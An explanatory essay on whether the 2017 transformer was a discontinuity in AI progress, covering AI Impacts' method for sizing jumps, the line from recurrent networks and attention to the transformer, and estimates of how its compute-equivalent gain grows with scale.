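# How algorithmic breakthroughs such as the transformer produce sudden jumps in capability after long unseen progress

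## How a jump in technology is told apart from a trend

Most technologies improve in small steps that few people outside the field follow, but occasionally one seems to leap. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual example is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017 and that underlies ChatGPT and most other systems that write text. A common explanation of such leaps is that small improvements build up unnoticed for years until a single breakthrough turns them into a change that everyone can see. Whether that explanation is right depends on what "leap" means. It could mean a sudden rise in what a technology can do or a lasting change in how fast it improves, and the public may take notice at a different time from either.

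A case can be made for dating the transformer's leap to 2015, 2017 or 2022. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues tested the design on translation from English into German. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, which was more than 2 points above the best earlier result. Yet most of its parts were years old. Its central component is attention, a mechanism by which a system weighs how much each word of a text matters to the word it is working on. Translation researchers already used attention in 2015, when *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* reported that it added 2.8 BLEU points to an existing system. That was a larger gain than the transformer's, though from a lower starting point. Vaswani and colleagues also took several other components from earlier work,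 including the training procedure. They changed the design by building everything around attention and dropping the word-by-word processing on which earlier translation systems relied. Specialists noticed, but most other people did not until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022.

### Networks, training and loss

The transformer is a kind of neural network, a program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on the network's parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large language model has billions. A training procedure sets them automatically. It runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with the next example. For a language model, the right answer is the next piece of an existing text, so almost any writing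 can serve as training material.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it is proportional to the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps, so a model twice as large that trains for twice as many steps needs four times as much. The larger transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶, more than four million times as much, according to an expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute is only an input, though, and later models do not always need more of it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic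 released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can't show progress among weak systems, which all score near zero, or among strong ones, which all score near the maximum. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale. A prominent example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress.

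Specialists also track pretraining loss, which needs no test questions. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, consists of the next-piece prediction described above, and the loss is the model's average error at it, usually on text it was not trained on. To compute the loss, they take the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over all the pieces. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of ln 2 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely pieces.

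The chief scientists of two leading companies disagree about how much loss captures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI argues that developers' other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, which makes progress on loss the key to the rest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic replies that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on the second stage of training. In that stage, called reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task and training strengthens the ones that score well. Models learn to solve science problems and write code this way, among other things.

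Loss levels are also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into pieces in its own way and trains on its own data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that one can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

### Sizing a discontinuity

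AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to compare jumps in fields as far apart as bridges and explosives. It therefore sized each one in years: how long would the earlier trend have needed to deliver the same progress? AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. One takes the last recorded value, works out from the earlier rate of progress what value to expect by now, and sees how far the new value exceeds it. On a linear trend:

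years = (new value − expected value) ÷ yearly progress

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. At that rate, it would be 610 today. If a new device reaches 800, it exceeds the trend by 190, and dividing by 2 gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

Many technologies improve by a steady percentage instead, and then the excess is a ratio. A measure that grows by a factor *g* each year grows by *g*ᵗ in *t* years, so the size of the discontinuity is the *t* at which *g*ᵗ equals the new value divided by the expected one. Taking logarithms:

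years = ln(new value ÷ expected value) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If a measure doubles every ten years, it grows by a factor of about 1.072 a year. A device four times better than the trend predicts is then two doublings, or 20 years, ahead of the trend (ln 4 ÷ ln 1.072 ≈ 20). If the device is instead four times better than the last record, and that record is five years old, it is 15 years ahead, because five years of improvement were already expected.

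AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if it delivers ten to a hundred years of progress at once, and large if it delivers a hundred or more. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

Measured in years of progress at the previous rate, a tenfold improvement equals 332 years in a field that doubles its performance every century, but little more than three years in a field that doubles it every year. This matters for AI because a fast-moving field can make a very large advance without a large discontinuity.

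Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that warship size followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a vertical line, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly show another shape. This is reasonable, but it means that some discontinuities are partly a result of that assumption.

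Sometimes a trend changes slope, which can happen without any single model standing far off the line. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Over several years, a change in slope can matter more than a jump because its effect keeps growing. The two can also happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance, a jump that AI Impacts estimates was equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year before the jump, and it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year afterwards.

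### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often use a different measure for AI methods. A better algorithm and more compute can both raise a model's score, so researchers can express an algorithm's value as the compute it saves. Davidson and colleagues (2023) called this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a score and the new method needs 10²⁰, the gain is 10.

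Published results seldom include two models that perform equally well. Davidson and colleagues therefore look for a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger one without it, where the two are otherwise as similar as possible. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain, because the larger model would need even more compute to match the smaller one's performance.

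In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain in general terms as a function *f*(*C*) such that the new method with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) FLOP matches the old method with *C* FLOP. The gain can change with the amount of compute, so a figure such as "ten times" means little without the scale at which it was measured.

One can convert a compute-equivalent gain into years of progress, given the rate at which algorithms usually improve. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Hernandez and Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a new method with a gain of 10 would be a discontinuity of a little over four years. This is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, even though the method would cut the compute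 needed for a given result by nine-tenths.

### Underlying and visible measures

An underlying measure is a quantity that specialists track while a technology improves, such as a model's loss or an aircraft's range. A visible measure is a result that outsiders notice, such as victory in a contest or a product people use. An invention affects many measures of both kinds. AI Impacts lists eight for the cotton gin alone, from cotton ginned per worker per day to the number of injuries.

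The choice of measure can decide whether there was a jump at all. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took over a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts calculates that the cable delivered 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But Grace points out that the cable was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

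Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, show the same split in AI. Their pretraining losses were almost identical, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by oaoage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, about 0.876, but scored only 137 on the index. An observer who saw only the losses would have found almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3 and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above both. To judge whether the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 was a discontinuity, and how large, an observer would also need to know how fast the index had been rising before.

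In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when loss is held constant. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, roughly half of the progress on the index is not reflected in the loss.

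### Four questions for a supposed leap

A remembered leap is too vague to test as it stands. Four questions make it definite:

1. What had built up beforehand, and who could see it?
2. What did the new step add?
3. How large was the jump, and on which measure?
4. Who foresaw it?

The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1957, was a jump in how fast a weapon could be delivered, but it may not have been a jump in the speed of rockets. It cut the minimum time from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, which amounted to about 500 years of progress in delivery speed. Grace's explanation is that the speed and range of rockets could have grown quite steadily beforehand without affecting the record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic, because no rocket could yet fly that far. A ballistic missile coasts without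 power for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cover the distance, and the record was bound to leap as soon as any missile could do so. Grace argues that anyone who watched rocket speeds gain on aircraft speeds could have predicted this. That is a weaker claim than that somebody did predict it, and the two are easy to confuse in hindsight.

Who could see the underlying progress in AI has varied widely over time. Anyone could read the published papers that contained the transformer's ingredients, but OpenAI's loss figures stayed inside the company until Pachocki published them in November 2026. Even full access to the loss figures may not have been enough to foresee what the models would be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment on those figures by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which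 capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

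## The transformer and the sequence models before it

Many of the parts that the transformer took from earlier work began as fixes for an older design, the recurrent network. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and summarizes what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it recomputes at each word.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, write the step in this form:

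hₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the list of numbers representing word *t*, hₜ is the state after that word, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training such a network requires tracing an error at the last word back through every earlier step. Schmidhuber (2019) recounts in *Deep Learning* that his student Sepp Hochreiter showed in 1991 that this error signal usually shrinks rapidly or grows out of bounds. If each step keeps 90% of the signal, about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. The network then can't learn that a word at the start of a long sentence matters to one at the end. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), which adds a memory that carries the signal from step to step without shrinking it.

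LSTMs took almost two decades to reach most people. Schmidhuber writes that computing had to become a thousand times cheaper before LSTMs could translate well. By 2017, when the transformer was about to displace them, they were producing over 30 billion translations a week at Facebook and recognising speech on Android phones.

### From a single summary to attention

Sutskever and colleagues at Google translated English into French with two LSTMs. The encoder reduced each English sentence to 8,000 numbers, and the decoder wrote a French sentence from them. An ensemble of five such systems, which pools the predictions of separately trained networks, scored 34.81 BLEU, compared with 33.30 for a conventional system without neural networks. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*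 (2015) rates the ensemble's score as equal to the best non-neural results, which is generous, since Sutskever and colleagues put the best system of 2014 at 37.0.

Distance between words was still a problem, as one of their tricks shows. When they fed in English sentences backwards, a single network's score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They could not fully explain this, but thought it helped to bring the first English words closer to the first French ones.

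In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, blamed the fixed-size summary, because the encoder had to squeeze a sentence of any length into the same number of values. They instead kept the encoder's state at every word and used a method called attention to combine those states. Before writing each French word, the decoder scored all the English positions for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the states.

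Attention raised the score of an otherwise similar recurrent network from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality no longer fell on sentences of 50 words or more. The gain of almost 9 points was more than four times the transformer's margin over the best earlier English–German system. But the conventional system scored 33.30 on the same test. Bahdanau and colleagues overtook it, by 36.15 to 35.63, only after longer training and only on sentences without words unknown to their system. The biggest improvement in this history therefore came in a system that was not yet the best available. A user of translation software would have had no reason to notice it, but specialists did. By November 2015, according to *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015), several groups had found attention crucial to encoder–decoder systems.

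The other ingredients arrived over the next few years. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the training signal can bypass the layer. This made very deep networks trainable. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier traces the idea from Hochreiter's analysis and the LSTM to two network designs of 2015, Highway Networks and ResNet. Layer normalisation (2016) rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a steady range. The Adam optimiser (2015) adjusts the size of each training step separately for each parameter. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) who reimplemented the transformer found that replacing Adam with the simpler procedure used for LSTMs seemed to fail.

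Self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another instead of to a text in another language, also came before the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues cite four papers from 2016 and 2017 that used it for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarisation. One of the four used no recurrent network. Its co-author Jakob Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the project that became the transformer.

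### How the transformer works

*A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) describes the result as a network that is in some sense "all attention". For every word, the transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, by multiplying the word's current representation by three tables of parameters. The query represents the information needed from other words, the key represents what other words' queries are matched against, and the value represents the information passed on to other words. These descriptions are loose because training sets the tables and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning.

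Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, uses the word "bank" to introduce the design because its meaning depends on whether a word such as "river" or "road" appears nearby. In the sentence "River banks flood", "banks" might have the query (2, 1, 0, 1). The network multiplies this query by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. If the key for "River" is (2, 0, 1, 0), the result is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. The network then divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which here is √4 = 2. To turn these scores into weights, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each resulting value by their total, an operation called softmax.

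| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| banks | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| flood | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The output for "banks" is the weighted average of the values, 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (10, 10), or about (7.55, 3.35). Two-thirds of it comes from "River". With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, the calculation for the whole sentence becomes one formula:

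Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Here dₖ is the length of each key. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the division by √dₖ, this is the same as an existing form of attention. They added the division because longer keys tend to give larger products. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance dₖ. Large products make softmax put almost all the weight on one word. Small changes to the parameters then have hardly any effect, which stalls training. Even in this small example, "River" would get 87% of the weight without the division.

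A single weighted average blends all the information a word might need from its neighbours. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. The base model, the smaller one Vaswani and colleagues tested, has eight heads with keys of length 64, which together take about as much computation as one head with keys of length 512. With only one head, quality dropped by 0.9 BLEU.

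Attention alone also ignores word order. If the sentence were "flood banks River", the calculation above would give the same output for "banks". To mark the order, the transformer adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's representation before the first layer. The first two numbers are the sine and cosine of the word's position, which gives (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. Later pairs change more slowly, to distinguish positions that are far apart. Vaswani and colleagues also let the network learn its own position numbers and got nearly identical results.

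After attention, a small conventional network processes each word separately. Both steps have a residual connection and layer normalisation. The encoder and decoder each stack six such layers. The decoder's layers also attend to the encoder's output, much as in Bahdanau and colleagues' system.

### What changed without recurrence

A recurrent network cannot compute the state at word 50 until it has computed the state at word 49, even in training, when the whole correct translation is available in advance. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, so much of their capacity goes unused while the network processes the sentence word by word. In October 2017 Illia Polosukhin, presenting the work of Vaswani and colleagues, listed this first among the problems with recurrent networks.

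A transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. During training, the decoder predicts every word of the translation at once, each from the correct words before it. It could copy the answer if it also had access to the words that follow, so a mask sets their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. A trained transformer also reads the source sentence in parallel, but it still writes the translation one word at a time.

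Vaswani and colleagues compare recurrent and self-attention layers for a text of *n* words, each represented by *d* numbers. A recurrent layer needs on the order of *n* sequential steps and *n* × *d*² operations. Self-attention needs a constant number of sequential steps and on the order of *n*² × *d* operations. For a sentence of 50 words with *d* = 512, that is about 13.1 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for self-attention, ignoring constant factors. The two counts are equal at 512 words, and at 5,000 words self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer.

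Most of the tenfold saving in arithmetic on short sentences disappears when the whole transformer layer is counted, because the small network that follows attention takes on the order of *n* × *d*² operations, as the recurrent layer does. The transformer's lasting advantage is that fewer steps have to happen one after another. Self-attention also connects any two words directly, whereas in a recurrent network the signal between the first and last words has to pass through all the words between them.

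By 2017 the slowness of recurrence was a recognised problem, and several teams were working on it. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two translation systems from shortly before the transformer, replaced recurrence with convolution, in which each layer combines only neighbouring words. Like the transformer, they could process all positions in parallel. But they needed several layers to relate distant words, and the number of operations grew with the distance, logarithmically in ByteNet and linearly in ConvS2S.

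### The claim for 1991

Schmidhuber dates the principle behind the transformer to 1991, when he published a system in which one network sets the parameters of another as it reads. He now calls it the "unnormalized linear transformer". *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) gives the mathematical argument. Without softmax, the output of attention for a query *q* is V(Kᵀ*q*), where the keys and values are now columns. This equals (VKᵀ)*q*, because moving the brackets doesn't change the result. The table VKᵀ does not depend on the query, so a network can build it up as it reads, adding one term for each word, and then apply it to any query.

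The example above shows the equivalence in numbers. Without softmax or scaling, the weights for "River", "banks" and "flood" would be 4, 2 and 0, and the output would be 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) = (40, 20). The 1991 method would first combine the keys and values into a table with the rows (20, 0, 30, 0) and (0, 10, 30, 10). Multiplying this table by the query (2, 1, 0, 1) also gives (40, 20).

But the softmax in the 2017 design prevents the multiplications in attention from being regrouped. Without it, a model can store word associations in a table of fixed size, but Schlag and colleagues point out that such a table can hold only a limited number before they interfere with one another. The standard transformer avoids this by keeping every key and value, so its memory grows with the text.

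The replies to Schmidhuber accept his mathematics but dispute his account of the history. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* objects that the word "attention" does not occur in the 1992 paper he cited. This objection is weak because a method can exist under another name, and Schlag and colleagues note that Schmidhuber wrote of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993. Turing Post's other points are stronger. Schmidhuber did not make the method work in practice, and there is no evidence that it influenced Bahdanau, who says the idea arose independently in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory. akmaier takes a middle position, crediting the 1991 work with the core linear calculation and the 2017 work with the combination that worked on real text.

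That division of credit seems right. Few people used the idea behind the 1991 system for decades, and the translation systems that improved year by year descended from the LSTM, so the 1991 system was not the start of the long unseen progress that is supposed to precede a leap. Bahdanau thinks attention was bound to appear once GPUs were powerful enough. If he is right, hardware improvements explain the timing better than a slow accumulation of work on attention does.

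### The results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues compared their base model and a larger "big" model with the leading systems. The rows below include GNMT (Google's LSTM-based translator) and a "mixture of experts" (a network that uses only some of its parts for each word).

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
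| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and the big model in three and a half days. In German, the base model beat the best ensemble by almost a point with about one twenty-third of its training compute. In French, however, the base model came last in the table, and the big model beat the best ensemble by only half a point.

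Even these margins vary between versions of the paper. The abstract on the conference's website gives 27.5 for German, about 1 point above the best ensemble instead of 2, and 41.1 for French, slightly below the best ensemble in the table.

How many years of earlier progress the German result represents depends on which earlier scores it is compared with. The best BLEU score for a single model rose from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.03 in January 2017, and the big transformer, which appeared in June, was less than two months ahead of that trend. The best score for an ensemble rose only from 26.30 in September 2016 to 26.36 in May 2017, and the transformer was more than 20 years ahead of that trend. Each trend is based on only two scores, so AI Impacts' rule for a robust discontinuity would exclude both. The gain in BLEU was real, but we can't tell from these scores whether it was a discontinuity.

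Specialists nevertheless recognized the paper's importance at once. One NIPS reviewer called it "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to replicate it. That reviewer found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves" and considered their successful combination the achievement. A second reviewer thought the architecture entirely novel, put the gain at about 1 BLEU point, and asked for a test on long sentences, where direct connections between distant words should help most. Years later, Bahdanau recalled telling his labmates when he saw the paper that recurrent networks were dead.

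Much of the excitement was about training speed, which Uszkoreit announced on 31 August 2017 had increased by as much as tenfold. He also reported that the transformer, with little adaptation, outperformed all but one of the specialised systems researchers had built over decades for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. This was early evidence that the design was useful beyond translation, and Google was already trying it on images and video.

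Others in the field took longer to study it. danieltakeshi (2019), in *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing*, called it "perhaps the most groundbreaking result" in deep learning in 2017, but had only just got round to learning the details, partly because a university course had set homework on them. To machine translation researchers, then, the transformer looked like a leap in 2017, mainly because it made good systems quicker and cheaper to train. The most enthusiastic NIPS reviewer expected it to significantly affect language processing "almost instantly", and none of the three reviewers mentioned any use outside that field.

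## How much the transformer gained, and why small tests understated it

The 2017 translation scores cover one task at one scale, so they are a poor guide to how much the transformer helped the far larger language models that came later. Its compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs is a better guide, but published estimates range from 3 times to several hundred times. Much of that spread arises because the gain is larger when measured at larger amounts of compute.

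### An estimate from published models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 evaluations of existing language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard bodies of text. They recorded each model's loss, number of parameters, amount of training text and publication date. They then fitted a formula in which loss falls as models and datasets grow, and each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying both by a fixed factor. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 to 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

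At that rate, improvements in methods from 2014 to 2023 would be worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted this extrapolation because nothing in their data showed a gain even half that large. They also warned that some methods might bring little benefit in small models.

The formula isolates the transformer's effect by lowering every transformer's loss by the same proportion. The best fit was a reduction of 4.6% in the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even this small reduction was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At the field's usual rate, that is nearly two years of progress.

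This method assumed that progress was steady. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of extra scale changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. Published models are too few and too varied to show which formula is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 analysis that used benchmark scores instead of loss, had a similar problem because too few of its starting models spanned several orders of magnitude of compute. Selection can also bias the estimates. Developers who use more data may have better or worse methods than their rivals, and the statistics can then confuse the effect of the data with the effect of the methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a first-pass estimate that this bias overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

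### Training the old designs again

Gundlach and colleagues avoided these problems by training old and new designs themselves. (They revised their results in November 2026, and earlier posts quote different figures.) They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped individual parts of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters for alternatives and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

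| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Marking word order by rotating queries and keys instead of adding sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function in the small network after attention | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

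Multiplying the gains measured for individual components overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the design of 2017, by reverting four components at once. The separate results implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

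The modern transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from the literature for improvements they had not tested: 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 times for better datasets and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying all four factors gives a gain of about 76 times, which is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' trend implies.

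Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor when they varied the size of the models. They trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of many sizes on the same web text, and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design. At a more demanding loss threshold, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 times. The two kinds of transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate. Years of refinements had slightly reduced the compute needed to train a transformer at every scale, whereas the switch from LSTMs had changed how much a model improved with each further increase in compute. By extending the fitted curves, they estimate that this switch made training about 77 times more efficient at the compute of 2017 and 352 times more efficient at the compute of 2023.

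### Why the gain grows

Some of a language model's loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues put this floor at 1.9 for their data. The excess above the floor roughly follows a power law, which means that each tenfold rise in compute cuts it by the same percentage. If *C* is compute, then:

old method's excess loss = A × C^(−a)

new method's excess loss = B × C^(−b)

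The constants A and B set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how steeply it falls. For the new method to match what the old one achieves with compute *C*, it needs an amount *C′* such that B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a). Solving for *C′* and dividing gives:

C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

gain = C ÷ C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with scale. For example, if a = 0.07 and b = 0.1, the power is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, the gain doubles each time the old method's compute rises tenfold. The table shows what happens if the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

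| Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 8 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 32 |
| 10²² | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 126 |

A researcher who compared these methods at 10¹⁴ FLOP would reject the one that is better at larger scales. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the two would perform equally, and only tests at several sizes would show that one improves faster with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, which are close to the ones in this example. With those exponents, the gain grows by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in compute.

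Droppo and Elibol (2021) had seen the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, LSTMs beat transformers at small sizes but improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.167 against 0.197 for transformers. Putting these exponents into the formula above gives a gain that grows by a factor of only about 1.4 for each tenfold rise in compute. This supports the direction of Gundlach and colleagues' result but not its size. The tests in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* suggest that small experiments in general can understate an improvement. The changes that paper classed as dependent on compute, all of them to the attention mechanism, did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

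### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large gain came from a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into model size. Ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow roughly in step, at about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla result, after their model. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the old rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, while the new one gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens.

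Assuming the new rule is right, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute it saves over the old one. By their formula, the saving is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels, and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. This may explain why the error in the old rule lasted two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of very expensive runs.

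Gundlach and colleagues combine these two gains with a factor of 2.6 for everything else to reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction supply 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which they use because gains multiply. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a total 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues think that better data, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could account for the difference.

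### Progress that depends on the baseline

When a gain grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on what new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the same models' advantage over ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every word, stays at 2 times.

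Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones until 2025, while the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold. Ho and colleagues' method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed after the switch. Much of the smooth trend since 2017 could have arisen this way, with the benefit of the transformer growing as compute increased.

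*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence against a constant multiplier as conclusive. Ho is more cautious in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts that scale dependence probably matters a great deal and that his own 2024 estimate left it out, but he is reluctant to rely heavily on one study that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

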